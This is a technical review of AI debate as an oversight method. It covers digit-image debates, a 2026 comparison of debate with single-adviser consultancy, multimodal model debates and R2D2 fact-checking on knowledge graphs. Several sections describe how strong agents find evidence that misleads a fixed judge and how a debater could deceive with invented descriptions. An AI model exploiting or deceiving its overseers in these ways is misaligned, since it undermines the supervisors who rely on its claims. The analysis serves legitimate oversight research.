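Their most informative result concerns the order of play. In the original experiment, the honest debater gained 17.4 points with four pixels and 14.1 with six by moving second against a free liar, but only about three against a committed one. Irving and colleagues had expected some advantage because the judge sees which pixels have been revealed but not in what order. The second debater can therefore use any winning strategy available to the first, treating each of its opponent's moves as a reply to the move it is about to make.

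Kovařík's team varied the search from no rollouts, which amounts to random play, up to 100,000 per move. The advantage of moving second was very large for weak debaters and mostly disappeared for strong ones. If the advantage came from being able to respond to the opponent, strong debaters should have kept it. The team guessed instead that the second debater has an easier search because it always has fewer moves left to look through.

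Part of the gap in the 2018 results probably comes from imperfect search and would shrink with more computing power. At the last move of a six-pixel debate, a program chooses from about 145 pixels and can try each one many times in 10,000 rollouts. One move earlier, there are about 21,000 combinations of its own move and the reply, more than it can try.

This complicates the test that reverses the speaking order, because the mathematics behind it assumes optimal play. With weaker debaters, an experimenter would first have to increase the search effort and see whether the gap closes.

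Kovařík's team had little computing power, and they tested the strongest debaters on the fewest images. They evaluated random play on 10,000 images, 100 rollouts on 4,000 and 1,000 rollouts on 400, but used only 100 images each for 10,000 and 100,000 rollouts. With 100 images, a win rate near 89% has a margin of error of about plus or minus six points. The honest win rate was lower at 100,000 rollouts than at 10,000, and the team thought the small samples might be the reason. A sample of 100 images is large enough to show a very large second-mover advantage shrinking, but it could easily be too small to detect the three-point difference that remained in the original experiment against a committed liar.

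### When a debate promotes the truth

When debaters choose their own answers, as in the original proposal, the important question is which answer a debater would choose if it only wanted to win. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* formalizes this by measuring how far the winning answer can be from the truth in any equilibrium of the whole game, including the choice of answers. A debate is truth-promoting in a given world if that distance is always zero, and ε-truth-promoting if it is never more than ε. A debate has either property overall if it has it in every possible world. A weaker version requires only that the error, averaged over worlds and the debaters' random choices, be at most ε.

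For digits, where an answer is either right or wrong, Kovařík's team defined truth-promoting debate using a ten-by-ten table. Each entry gives the expected result when one debater claims the digit for that row, the other claims the digit for that column, and both then argue as well as possible. The table defines a game in which each debater chooses a digit to claim. The debate is truth-promoting if the game's only equilibrium is for both debaters to claim the true digit.

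Some tables have several equilibria, or one in which the debaters choose at random among several digits. For these cases the team defined a truth-promotion likelihood, which is the probability that a debater claims the true digit when an equilibrium is picked uniformly at random.

A win rate can be a poor guide to the truth-promotion likelihood. Suppose the image is a 4, and the claim "4" beats every other digit except 9, while "9" beats everything. The truth wins eight of its nine pairings, or 89%, but both debaters would always claim 9, so the likelihood is zero. Suppose instead that 9 beats 4, 4 beats 7 and 7 beats 9, and that all three beat the remaining digits. The debaters would then choose among the three at random, as in rock-paper-scissors, and the likelihood would be one third. Irving and colleagues counted the most successful of the nine lies, which gives the liar a win in both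 cases.

Averaging over the order of play also hides cases where the true answer has no advantage. If a debater defending the true answer beats a particular false answer only when moving second, the average counts this as half a win. But if the starting player is chosen at random, each answer wins half the time, so a debater has no reason to prefer the true one based on its chance of winning.

The 2018 figures allow a rough estimate of how often claiming the truth is the only equilibrium. In a game that ends in a win or loss, with a random starting player, this happens exactly when the true digit beats all nine lies from both positions. With six pixels, the honest debater beat every lie on 87.4% of images when moving first and on 90.4% when moving second, so it must have done both on between 77.8% and 87.4% of images. For four pixels, the range is 70.5% to 83.8%. Both ranges lie below the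 reported averages of 88.9% and 85.2%, but their upper ends are within 1.5 percentage points of those averages. The ranges also assume that the search found the best moves, which it may not have.

Calculating the full likelihood takes more work, because it also depends on how false answers do against each other. Each image has 45 pairs of digits, and only nine include the true digit. Kovařík's team left this measurement for future work, but they used debate outcomes to train a digit classifier without true labels, which comes closer to the original proposal's intended use of debate.

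### What the digit game leaves out

Because every revealed pixel is real, the game barely tests the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018), a research agenda for training AI systems from human feedback, called the digit results promising but raised two questions: whether the claim would hold for statements that are hard to check, and whether people could judge accurately if the debaters were much better than the judges at persuasion and deception. In the digit game, the judge was a program and checking the facts took no effort.

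The judge was also not given information about which debater had revealed each pixel, and its scores did not depend on which digits the debaters had claimed. The rules used those claims only afterwards, to compare two of the scores. In the game between 5 and 6, a judge that took the protocol into account could have treated the fact that the debater arguing for 6 had shown only the lower curve as a sign that it had no better evidence. The network instead scored those pixels as if they were a random sample, which probably helped the liar, since random samples rarely contain three pixels that imitate another digit. Taking the protocol into account could also make the judge more accurate for the wrong reason, if it learned to recognise the honest debater by its habits instead of weighing the evidence.

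Irving and colleagues assigned the sides, so they could not measure selection accuracy directly. They expected training to favour honesty if honesty beats every lie. In their results, however, at least one lie wins on about one image in nine, and on those images their argument gives no reason to expect honesty from a debater that optimises only for winning.

The most important gap is the lack of a consultancy baseline. An adviser with no opponent could use all six pixels for its own case and might do better than a debate, or it might find the few pixels that best fool the judge. *Quantilized debate and consultancy in image environments* (2026) redesigns the experiment to add this comparison and trains judges on the evidence that the agents choose.

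## Image debates compared with a single adviser

In the 2026 redesign of the digit game, a consultant can pick all the evidence for its own answer, so comparing it with debate shows whether an opponent contributes anything. The agents also choose which answer to defend, which let the researchers measure how often they choose the true one, called selection accuracy. An opponent helps greatly when strong agents face a fixed judge, but the benefit nearly disappears once the judge has trained on the kind of evidence it will see.

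### A game small enough to search completely

The redesign divides each image into 36 cells and shows the judge four of them. A consultant names a class and reveals all four cells. In a debate, the first debater names a class and each side reveals two cells, either both at once or one at a time, taking turns. There are only 58,905 ways to choose four cells, so in the games with a fixed judge the programs could work through every possible line of play. This meant an honest debater could no longer lose because its search had missed a good move, as it could in 2018.

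Consultants and first debaters don't aim to be right. They name whichever class they expect to score highest with the judge.

The images came from MNIST, from Fashion-MNIST and from CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs of animals and vehicles. The researchers also made a "whitened" version of each collection, giving every class the same average image and removing the correlations between pixels. A classifier that only adds up weighted pixel values can then do no better than guess, so the judge has to find subtler patterns. (The transformation depends on an image's true class and may leave traces of it behind. A network that could see whole images classified whitened clothing with 97.0% accuracy but ordinary clothing with only 90.5%.)

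The fixed judge, like the one in 2018, was trained on random evidence. Given four random cells, it identified 60.6% of digits correctly. To test how much choosing better cells could help, the researchers wrote a program that searched for the four cells most likely to make the judge agree with the full-image network. With those cells, the judge identified 99.2% of digits correctly, and its accuracy was within 2.3 points of the full-image network's on all six collections.

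That is a generous estimate of what good evidence can achieve. If carefully chosen cells can make the judge pick the right class on nearly every image, other cells can probably make it pick a wrong one.

### Three ways to score the opponent

Under the simplest rule, the opponent names no class and only picks cells that lower the judge's score for the first debater's class. Because the opponent has no claim of its own to defend, the researchers worried that its criticism would make the judge too doubtful of correct claims.

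Under the early-claim rule, the opponent must also name a class right after learning the first debater's, and it may name the same one. The first debater's result is the judge's score for the first debater's class minus the score for the opponent's. The late-claim rule uses the same calculation, but the opponent names its class only after all four cells are visible.

Suppose the image is a 4 and the first debater says so. The table shows its result for two invented endings.

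| Judge's final scores | Pure critic | Opponent claimed 9 early | Opponent claimed 4 early | Opponent claims last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4: 50%, 9: 40% | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0 | 0 (it claims 4) |
| 4: 35%, 9: 55% | 0.35 | −0.20 | 0 | −0.20 (it claims 9) |

The early-claim rule has an obvious flaw. If the first debater's class is so strong that every rival would lose, the opponent's best choice is to name the same class. The result is then zero whatever the cells show, so neither side has any reason to reveal something useful. An opponent that claims last can't guarantee a tie this way and still has to look for cells that would let another class overtake the first debater's.

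Forbidding identical answers, as in the 2018 game, would also fix the problem. The researchers advise against it because nobody has a reliable way to tell whether two answers to an open-ended question are really different.

### Limiting how hard an agent optimises

The researchers varied the agents' strength with quantilization. A quantilized agent ranks its options by expected score, then picks one at random from the best *k*. It always picks the top-ranked option when *k* is 1 and plays completely at random when *k* equals the number of options.

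The technique limits the expected harm an agent can do. An agent that picks at random from the top 1% of its options is at most 100 times as likely to choose any given option as an agent that picks at random from all of them. Its expected harm is therefore at most 100 times that of random behaviour, which is reassuring if random behaviour is very safe.

In the image game, quantilization applies only to the choice of cells. An agent that picked its class at random would be wrong most of the time, so every agent names the class with the highest average score over the sets of cells it might show. The weakest consultant picks cells at random, so it names the class that the judge favours on average over all 58,905 sets.

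The weakest consultant averages the judge's answers over random sets. On digits, it names the right class 93.5% of the time, compared with 60.6% when the judge sees one random set. The judge makes different mistakes on different sets, and averaging cancels most of them. A protocol has to beat this average before its accuracy can be credited to an agent's skill in choosing evidence.

### Strong agents and a fixed judge

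The next table gives selection accuracy when the agents play perfectly. The debates use the pure-critic rule and alternate one cell at a time.

| Images | Judge averaged over all sets | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 93.5% | 90.4% | 95.3% |
| MNIST, whitened | 94.7% | 72.0% | 93.3% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 79.4% | 72.6% | 79.6% |
| Fashion-MNIST, whitened | 72.5% | 50.6% | 73.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | 49.1% | 40.9% | 47.8% |
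| CIFAR-10, whitened | 44.4% | 31.5% | 40.3% |

Consultancy got worse almost steadily as the consultant chose its cells more carefully, ending 3.1 to 22.8 points below the starting point, a blind consultant. Debate stayed close to the starting point throughout. With perfect play, debate finished 4.8 to 22.9 points above consultancy across both ways of taking turns.

An average over thousands of sets of cells is hard to skew, but a strong consultant needs to find only one set that misleads the judge. Suppose the judge recognizes a picture of a 4 from nearly every set. The best set for 4 scores 98%, but one unusual set scores 99% for 9, so a perfect consultant claims 9. In a debate, the first debater controls only two of the four cells, and the opponent can use the other two to counter the misleading evidence.

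The researchers conclude that the opponent acts mainly as a regulariser, meaning a constraint that keeps an optimiser away from extreme solutions. Their best evidence is that debate beat the average by only 0.4 to 2.9 points, even with two equally strong debaters at the strength that suited debate best. On whitened clothing, debate reached 75.4%, while the full-image network scored 97.0%. That gap should have been much smaller if the exchange had passed much of the debaters' knowledge to the judge.

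This reading is convincing for these images, but the protection could still be useful for other tasks. Averaging works here because random cells are informative and, on most images, favour the true class. The researchers point out that random lines from a book would rarely help anyone answer a question about it. A supervisor in that position couldn't rely on averaging, so an opponent that stops accuracy from collapsing might be very valuable. The image game doesn't test this, because a good average was always available.

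Language models show a similar contrast. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) found that judges answered questions about long texts more accurately when models had been trained to win debates, but training consultants to persuade brought no such improvement. Kenton and colleagues (2024) tested weak judges and found that stronger debaters modestly raised their accuracy.

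### What the judge itself got right

Consultancy looks better when measured by judge accuracy. On ordinary digits, perfect debaters raised the fixed judge's accuracy from 60.6% with random cells to 89.9%. By the 2018 comparison, this would count as a 29-point gain from debate. But a perfect consultant raised the same judge's accuracy to 90.4%, so on these images a single adviser was enough to produce the whole gain.

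On the other five collections, the judge was more accurate with perfect debaters than with a perfect consultant. But judge accuracy on those collections peaked when the consultant was 78% to 95% of the way to full strength. It rose as the consultant learned to pick better cells, then fell as the consultant began to exploit the judge. When each protocol ran at its best strength, the judge was more accurate with consultancy on four of the six collections. Finding that strength requires true labels, so a supervisor without them would have to guess where to stop.

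Debate is at a disadvantage on this measure because the opponent uses half the cells to try to lower the judge's score for the claimed class. When the researchers gave the first debater a stronger opponent, its claims became slightly more reliable in almost every case, but the judge's verdicts became less accurate. A strong critic is therefore the better choice if only the agent's answer will be used after training, even if the debates become harder to judge.

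### Judges that learn from the debates

A judge with limited computing power is at a further disadvantage if it treats hand-picked cells as a random sample. The researchers removed this further disadvantage by training judges on the cells that the agents chose.

At each step, the agents searched for their best play against the current judge, and the judge then updated its weights to better predict the true label from that play. The agents learned nothing between steps, so training couldn't fall into the cycles that Irving and colleagues had feared. Training on true labels isn't realistic for oversight, but it let the researchers check whether an opponent helps a judge trained on the game.

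An exhaustive search at every training step would have taken too long, so the researchers limited each protocol to 1,296 evaluations per image. The consultant tried 1,296 random sets of cells. In debates where each side revealed two cells at once, each debater considered 36 pairs, and in debates that alternated single cells, each considered six cells per move. The researchers also trained control judges, which received the four cells in a shuffled order so that they couldn't tell which side had revealed each cell.

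The table shows selection accuracy for judges that could also see what the agents claimed. Consultancy scored 94.4% on MNIST and 75.5% on whitened Fashion-MNIST.

| Rule | Cells per turn | MNIST: debate | MNIST: shuffled | Whitened clothing: debate | Whitened clothing: shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pure critic | 2 | 93.4% | 94.1% | 75.4% | 75.9% |
| Pure critic | 1 | 88.9% | 87.9% | 65.5% | 67.8% |
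| Early claim | 2 | 94.0% | 93.3% | 76.2% | 74.3% |
| Early claim | 1 | 88.3% | 88.1% | 67.5% | 66.0% |
| Late claim | 2 | 94.1% | 93.8% | 75.5% | 75.3% |
| Late claim | 1 | 88.8% | 87.6% | 66.8% | 66.0% |

No form of debate did meaningfully better than consultancy. The largest lead was 0.8 points, for debate with the early-claim rule on whitened clothing. Shuffling the cells usually made results only slightly worse and sometimes improved them, so these judges made little use of knowing who had revealed what. Lack of room for improvement might explain the small difference on MNIST, but not on whitened clothing, where both protocols were more than 20 points below the full-image network.

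Judge accuracy matched selection accuracy almost exactly in these runs. The judges had learned to accept nearly every claim, which worked reasonably well. Accepting a false claim that the cells contradicted would have increased a judge's training error, so the judges learned to give such claims low scores. An agent then usually scored highest by naming the true class, but it could still get a false claim accepted when four cells weren't enough to expose it.

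Training the judge improved consultancy about as much as adding an opponent had. On whitened clothing, consultancy rose from 50.6% with the fixed judge to 75.5% with a trained one, while debate with two cells per turn rose from 73.3% to about 76%. This is consistent with the idea that training the judge and adding an opponent correct the same weakness. However, the consultant facing a trained judge could examine only about 2% of the possible sets, so it also had fewer chances to find a misleading one, which may explain part of the gain.

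### Why shorter debates did better

Debates in which each side showed two cells at once scored higher than those that alternated single cells, by about 5 points on MNIST and 8 to 10 on whitened clothing. The researchers had no clear explanation, but a likely one is the limited search budget. Four successive choices allow far more possible sequences than two, and 1,296 evaluations cover only 0.09% of the four-choice sequences. With perfect play against the fixed judge, the two formats differed by less than half a point on every dataset.

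If too little search is responsible, the figures for alternating debates mostly reflect weak debaters and don't show that longer exchanges are worse. The same search budget may also weaken the debaters slightly in shorter debates. On CIFAR-10, with only 144 evaluations for each protocol, debate reached 46.0% and consultancy 44.9%, a difference the researchers judged not statistically significant.

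Some evidence from text suggests that extra turns add little. In *When does debate help a weak judge?*, a language model proposes a solution and a critic decides whether to agree with it. Judges did as well after reading only the solution and the critic's opening speech as when the two models also exchanged rebuttals.

### Two ways to train the wrong thing

The flaw in the early-claim rule appeared when the researchers hid the claims from the judge, as in 2018. On MNIST, the first debater chose the true digit in 88% to 94% of these debates, yet the judge was only about 58% accurate, slightly worse than an ordinary judge shown random cells. The debaters had often named the same digit, so neither gained anything by revealing informative cells, and the judge in effect saw random ones. The first debater still tended to name the right digit because that was the safest claim across a wide range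 of evidence.

Judge accuracy was 87.8% under the late-claim rule with two cells per turn, 92.3% under the pure-critic rule, and 95.8% under consultancy. The researchers recommend the late-claim rule for tests with language models, but the argument for it depends more on its incentives than on these scores.

In the same setting, shuffling the cells lowered judge accuracy from 92.3% to 87.0% under the pure-critic rule and from 85.2% to 73.7% when the debaters alternated. The judge may have used the order to identify which cells came from an adversary, or only to infer which digit the first debater was defending, information the other judges were given directly.

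When the judge could see the claims, its accuracy under the early-claim rule rose to 94.0%. Two debaters who named the same digit still had no reason to reveal anything useful, but the judge could simply accept their shared answer, so judge accuracy alone would have hidden the problem.

In another design, the judge produced a single number, its confidence that the first debater's claim was correct. The first debater tried to raise this number and the opponent tried to lower it. Selection accuracy collapsed even though the judge's training error fell steadily. Ten of thirteen judges ended between 9.8% and 10.3%, which is chance for ten classes, and the best reached only 20.4%.

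The judge was learning to predict whether a claim was true, which it can do well without leading agents to make true claims. If an agent names the right digit no more often than chance, a judge that rates every claim as 90% likely to be false is perfectly calibrated. The agent then gains nothing by naming the true digit, because every digit earns the same low score. The researchers advise training the judge on what the protocol should produce, in this case a probability for each possible answer. They don't know how to do this for open-ended questions, where nobody can list the answers in advance.

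### Evidence without arguments

The judges were small networks shown tiny images, and a more capable judge might make better use of an opponent. A more basic limit is that the debaters could only point at cells. A judge with unlimited computing power that saw only a few cells wouldn't need arguments, because it could work out everything those cells imply. The researchers therefore suspect that arguments help most when the judge lacks computing power rather than information.

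They did try a minimal kind of argument, in which a debater could send one bit along with each cell. The bit, a 0 or a 1, had no fixed meaning, so any meaning had to emerge during training. They tested this with the late-claim rule on whitened clothing and CIFAR-10, and compared each judge with one trained the same way without the bits.

The bits changed judge accuracy by between −1.0 and +0.3 points. The agents used them and the judges took them into account, but the messages mostly repeated the first debater's claim, which the judge could already see. Each bit carried 4 to 152 times as much information about the claim as it added about the true class. This is a fair test of whether a useful code emerges on its own, but it is only weak evidence about debate in language, because two bits per side can't express "the stroke you showed also appears in a 9" and the opponent has no way to ask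 for a check.

### Describing a picture to a judge who cannot see it

In *Debating for Better Reasoning*, Adhikari and Lapata (2025) had image debaters argue in natural language before a judge that could not see the picture. The debaters were four models that can process both images and text, each with about 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network). The judge was a text-only model with 32 billion parameters. Its only weakness was that it lacked access to the picture, and it may well have been better at reasoning than the debaters.

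The models answered questions from three collections. MME has yes-or-no questions about perception and knowledge, MMMU has college-level problems with diagrams and pictures, and MathVista has visual mathematics problems. Two models debated only when their answers differed, and each defended its own answer. Each debater first described the image for the judge. After two rounds of argument, the judge listed both sides' premises, rated them for qualities such as relevance and credibility, and checked whether each debater's best premises agreed with its own description of the image.

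In consultancy, one model defended its own answer while the judge questioned it. This avoids assigning the consultant an answer, which Elasky and colleagues consider a handicap.

The table shows accuracy on the disputed questions. "Alone" is the model's own accuracy, and the other columns give the judge's accuracy after consultancy with that model or after debates that included it.

| Model | Debate | Consultancy | Alone |
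|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL | 60.5% | 59.9% | 55.0% |
| LLaVA-OneVision | 58.6% | 55.3% | 45.2% |
| Molmo-D | 58.7% | 51.7% | 37.7% |
| Molmo-O | 59.3% | 46.5% | 30.7% |

Debate beat consultancy in every comparison, but its lead shrank from 12.8 points for the weakest model to 0.6 for the strongest. A judge that consults Molmo-O gets only Molmo-O's account, while in a debate it also gets the account of a model that is usually better. Much of the lead may therefore come from having a second source. Adhikari and Lapata didn't test a judge that read both image descriptions without any arguments, which would have separated the effect of a second source from the effect of debate. When one debater was much better than the other, as with Qwen2.5-VL and Molmo-O on MME, the judge's verdicts got worse under both protocols.

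In debate, each model persuaded the judge about as often as it was right, but in consultancy every model except Qwen2.5-VL was persuasive far more often than it was accurate. Some of this contrast follows from the rules. When two models disagree on a yes-or-no question in a debate, exactly one is right and exactly one wins, so their average win rate must equal their average accuracy. Two consultants who disagree on such a question can both persuade the judge, even though one of them must be wrong. Nearly half of the debates came from MME, which uses yes-or-no questions.

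A debater's description of an image can be false, unlike a pixel from the image. The judge could notice when a debater contradicted itself but could not check claims against the image, and Adhikari and Lapata acknowledge that an eloquent model could mislead the judge with an invented description. When language models debate a story hidden from the judge, verified quotations give the judge more reliable evidence.

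Elasky and colleagues cite tests of debate from 2024 that included tasks combining text with images, though Adhikari and Lapata describe their later study as, to their knowledge, the first of debate in such settings.

Finally, they trained models on the judge's written explanations, without any human labels, and tested them on a dataset left out of training. Explanations from debates raised the average accuracy of LLaVA-1.5, an older model that had taken no part in the debates, from 45.3% to 52.1%, while explanations from consultancy lowered it to 43.4%. For LLaVA-OneVision, the average rose from 63.2% to 67.5% with debate and to 65.0% with consultancy. Debate did better than consultancy with half as many training examples. But the judge was a reasoning model more than four times the size of the models it trained, so part of the gain may come from ordinary teaching by a larger model whose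 only weakness as a supervisor was that it could not see the images.

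## Debating agents on knowledge graphs

R2D2, which Hildebrandt and colleagues built to check facts in a knowledge graph, produces arguments that a person can read as sentences. In the image experiments, each piece of evidence was a pixel or a patch, which means little on its own. R2D2's agents also learn from experience, whereas those in the digit games searched for every move from scratch.

### Facts stored as triples

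R2D2 works on knowledge graphs, which store each fact as a triple of subject, relation and object, such as (Michael Jordan, plays for, Chicago Bulls). The subjects and objects, called entities, are the points of a network, and the relations are labelled arrows between them.

Real graphs leave out many true facts and contain some false ones. In *Bringing Light Into the Dark*, Ali, Berrendorf and colleagues (2020) give the example of a graph that lists Sarah as chief executive of Deutsche Bank but has no triple recording that she lives in Germany. Under the closed-world assumption, the missing triple means that she does not live there, while under the open-world assumption, which Hildebrandt and colleagues adopt, it is unknown whether she does.

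Triple classification means deciding whether a complete triple is true. Link prediction starts from a subject and a relation, such as (Sarah, studied at, ?), and ranks the possible objects. A program that classifies triples can also predict links by scoring every candidate object and ranking the candidates by score.

Most programs for these tasks represent each entity and relation by an embedding, a list of numbers learned from the graph. In TransE, the subject's numbers plus the relation's numbers should roughly equal the object's numbers, and a smaller mismatch means a more plausible triple. TransE is fast, but it works poorly when a person has two professions, because it pushes the numbers for both professions towards the same values. Like other embedding methods, it also gives users a score without the kind of evidence R2D2 supplies.

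### A debate about Nelson Mandela

One published debate concerns whether Nelson Mandela was an actor. Both agents receive the triple (Nelson Mandela, has profession, actor). Agent 1 always argues that the triple is true, and agent 2 always argues that it is false. Each argument consists of two steps through the graph, starting at Mandela. At each step, an agent may follow an arrow forwards or backwards, or stay where it is.

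Agent 1 goes from Mandela to Naomi Campbell, a friend, and from Campbell to Leonardo DiCaprio, whom she dated. Agent 2 goes from Mandela to his profession, lawyer, and from there to barrister, a type of lawyer. This published example has one argument per side, but in a full debate the agents take turns for three rounds, returning to Mandela each time, so the judge receives six arguments.

The judge is a neural network that sees the six paths, the relation and the object, but not the subject. It therefore has to decide whether somebody with this friend and this profession is an actor. One part of the network turns each path, together with the relation and object, into a list of numbers **y**. The judge adds up the six lists and computes a score:

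*t* = σ(**w** · ReLU(**W**(**y**₁ + **y**₂ + … + **y**₆)))

**W** and **w** are the judge's learned weights, ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and σ maps any number to the range from 0 to 1. Because the agents choose their steps partly at random, the program runs 50 debates on each triple and averages the scores. It accepts the triple if the average is above a threshold that the researchers set using separate data.

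The judge learns from true labels by minimising the standard cross-entropy loss, which is −log *t* for a true triple and −log(1 − *t*) for a false one. (The formula printed in the paper contains an error.) A score of *t* = 0.9 gives a loss of 0.11 if the triple is true and 2.30 if it is false.

The agents learn by reinforcement, which makes choices followed by high rewards more likely. To set the rewards, the judge scores each argument on its own and leaves out σ, so the score can be any number. Agent 1 receives this score as its reward, and agent 2 receives its negative. If the path to "lawyer" scored −1.5, agent 2 would receive 1.5.

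Because an untrained judge would give meaningless rewards, Hildebrandt and colleagues first trained only the judge, using paths from untrained agents, and then alternated between training the judge and training the agents. They also needed false triples, which a knowledge graph doesn't label, so they made one from each true triple by replacing its object with another that occurs with the same relation. For example, a nationality could be replaced by another nationality but not by a film. A few of these triples may be true facts that are missing from the graph.

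### Two searches that share a judge

The rewards would discourage rebuttal even if the agents could see each other's arguments, because an agent earns nothing extra for weakening its opponent's arguments.

Suppose the judge had only one hidden unit, with **w** equal to 1 (the real ones had 32 or 64 units). Before ReLU, agent 1's argument produces 2 and agent 2's produces −3. With only agent 1's argument, the judge's score would be 0.88. With both arguments, the sum is −1, which ReLU turns into zero, and the score drops to 0.50. Agent 2 has completely cancelled its opponent's argument, but its reward is zero because ReLU also turns −3 into zero when the judge scores agent 2's argument alone.

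This game isn't zero-sum, unlike the one in the 2018 proposal, because agent 1 gets the same reward for a path whatever agent 2 shows. The agents affect each other only over the course of training, by changing what the judge learns. Adding up the arguments discards their order, and the judge isn't told which agent found which path. Hildebrandt and colleagues tried a judge that read the arguments in sequence, but it was less accurate and the agents' arguments were worse.

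R2D2 is therefore better described as two opposed searches for evidence than as an exchange. A closer test of debate would show each agent the paths already presented and reward it for how much its path changes the judge's overall score.

### Results on three graphs

Hildebrandt and colleagues tested triple classification on two standard collections. FB15k-237 has about 310,000 facts, many of them about films, awards and sport. WN18RR has about 93,000 facts about how words relate to each other. The table shows accuracy and ROC AUC, which is the probability that a randomly chosen true triple scores higher than a randomly chosen false one. R2D2+ is a version of R2D2 that starts from embeddings trained with TransE.

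| Method | FB15k-237: accuracy | FB15k-237: ROC AUC | WN18RR: accuracy | WN18RR: ROC AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DistMult | 73.9% | 0.803 | 80.4% | 0.872 |
| ComplEx | 73.8% | 0.796 | 80.2% | 0.860 |
| TransE | 67.3% | 0.736 | 69.0% | 0.732 |
| TransR | 61.2% | 0.651 | 72.1% | 0.792 |
| SimplE | 70.3% | 0.756 | 72.2% | 0.742 |
| R2D2 | 75.1% | 0.848 | 72.6% | 0.808 |
| R2D2+ | 76.4% | 0.857 | 80.4% | 0.893 |

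In their conclusion, Hildebrandt and colleagues write that R2D2 beat every baseline on every measure on both collections. Their results on WN18RR don't support this. Plain R2D2 was nearly eight points less accurate than DistMult and ComplEx, and R2D2+ only tied with DistMult on accuracy, though it led on the other two measures. The abstract makes a narrower claim, mentioning only "several baselines".

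The result was probably poor because WN18RR has just over two facts per entity, compared with about 21 in FB15k-237, so the agents have few paths to choose from. The pretrained embeddings made up for this. TransE alone reached only 69.0%, so the agents and judge added a lot.

For link prediction, the researchers used four relations from FB15k-237 (profession, nationality, ethnicity and religion) and two from Hetionet, a graph of 2.25 million biomedical facts. The Hetionet tasks were to find genes associated with a disease and diseases that a drug could treat. The next table gives the mean reciprocal rank, or MRR, which averages 1 for a correct answer in first place, ½ for second place, ⅓ for third and so on. It also shows how often the correct answer came first and how often it came in the top ten. The strongest embedding method was TransR on FB15k-237 and SimplE on Hetionet.

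| Method | FB15k-237: MRR | First | Top ten | Hetionet: MRR | First | Top ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TransR | 0.543 | 39.1% | 81.6% | 0.144 | 4.9% | 34.0% |
| SimplE | 0.429 | 27.5% | 73.6% | 0.177 | 9.1% | 35.4% |
| MINERVA | 0.580 | 44.8% | 85.7% | 0.174 | 9.7% | 36.4% |
| R2D2 | 0.589 | 45.9% | 85.3% | 0.206 | 9.0% | 45.5% |

The comparison with MINERVA is the closest these results come to testing debate against a single agent. MINERVA's agent walks through the graph from the subject towards the answer, with no opponent. On FB15k-237, it did almost as well as R2D2. On Hetionet, R2D2 placed the right answer in the top ten much more often, though MINERVA put it first slightly more often. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the opponent, because R2D2 also has a trained judge, scores every candidate separately and averages 100 debates for each.

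Small leads over the embedding methods also deserve some suspicion. Ali and colleagues rebuilt 21 embedding models and ran several thousand experiments. They found that performance depends on the training method and loss function as well as the model's design, and that several designs can compete with the best when carefully configured. In *CoDEx*, a set of harder tests for knowledge graphs, Safavi and Koutra (2020) found that link-prediction scores for each model they tried varied by more than 30 points depending on the settings. All of their models did best with a cross-entropy loss, but the TransE and TransR baselines for R2D2 used a different loss. R2D2's lead of 1.2 points in accuracy over DistMult on FB15k-237 could easily come from such choices.

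### How much the question gives away

In a short companion paper, *Debate Dynamics for Human-comprehensible Fact-checking on Knowledge Graphs*, Hildebrandt, Quintero Serna and colleagues (2020) reported a preliminary experiment on five relations from FB15k-237: gender, profession, nationality, ethnicity and religion. Half the triples were true and half false, and the judge classified 82.4% of them correctly. This is well above the 50% expected from guessing, but the judge always receives the relation and the object, which alone can indicate whether a triple is true.

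Gender is the clearest case. Safavi and Koutra found that 78.41% of the gender entries in FB15k-237 are "male". If each true entry had one false copy with "male" and "female" swapped, a judge who accepted every "male" entry and rejected every "female" entry would be right 78.41% of the time without hearing any arguments.

Other relations can leak the answer in the same way. If most people in a graph are American and the false nationalities come evenly from the whole list, a triple that ends in "USA" is nearly always true. For link prediction, Safavi and Koutra tested a similar rule that ranks candidates only by how often they occur with the relation. The best embedding model did no better than this rule on 15% of the FB15k-237 test set.

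The way researchers make false triples also affects the scores. On two graphs from Wikidata, Safavi and Koutra's models classified 97% to 99% of triples correctly when the false ones had random objects. Accuracy fell to between 80% and 84% when the false triples were plausible and the researchers had checked that they were false. R2D2's false triples probably fall between these two kinds, since their objects are always of a suitable kind but nobody checked them by hand.

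The most basic missing control is therefore a judge trained on the relation and object alone. Another is a judge trained on random walks, with its output averaged over 50 sets of walks. Averaging over random evidence helped greatly in the 2026 image game, so it may account for some of R2D2's success. A third control would let one agent choose all six paths. Training R2D2 took at most four hours on one machine, so these tests would have taken little computing time.

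### Removing one agent's arguments

Hildebrandt and colleagues tested the two agents' roles by training R2D2 with both agents, then hiding one agent's arguments from the judge at test time. The judge accepted 18.8% more triples when it saw only the supporting agent's arguments than when it saw both agents' arguments, and 70.2% fewer when it saw only the opposing agent's. The researchers concluded that the debate worked as intended, with each agent finding arguments that the judge counted as evidence for its side.

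That conclusion is reasonable, because arguments that carried no information about the agent's side would be unlikely to push the judge in opposite directions. The size of the shifts is harder to interpret, because the judge had always added up six arguments and now added up three, with the same threshold for accepting a triple. Hiding three arguments at random would show how much of the change came from having fewer arguments.

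The researchers gave only the number of acceptances, not the accuracy, but the figures allow an estimate of the judge's accuracy without the supporting agent. If half of the test triples were true and the judge was 75.1% accurate with both agents, it accepted at most 74.9% of all triples. A 70.2% fall in acceptances leaves at most 22.3%. Even if all of those were true, the judge would be right on only 72.3% of triples. Removing the supporting agent therefore made the judge less accurate, at least with the threshold unchanged.

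That limit does not apply when the opposing agent is missing, so accuracy could fall, stay the same or rise when acceptances increase by 18.8%. The case without an opponent matters more for oversight, because it corresponds to an adviser who always argues that a claim is true. Hiding arguments at test time also isn't enough to settle whether an opponent helps. A fair comparison would train a judge with a single agent from the start, since that judge could learn to discount one-sided evidence.

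### People in the judge's place

The researchers also ran an online quiz in which people acted as the judge. They invited 109 people, and 44 took part (45 according to the supplementary material). Each participant saw ten statements about anonymous celebrities, five true and five false. Each statement came with the agents' six arguments in random order, and participants were not told which agent had found which argument.

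Participants answered 81.8% of the questions correctly. They were right 89% of the time when they felt rather or absolutely certain, and 68.4% of the time when they felt uncertain. The majority answer was correct for nine of the ten statements, and R2D2's judge was correct on the same nine.

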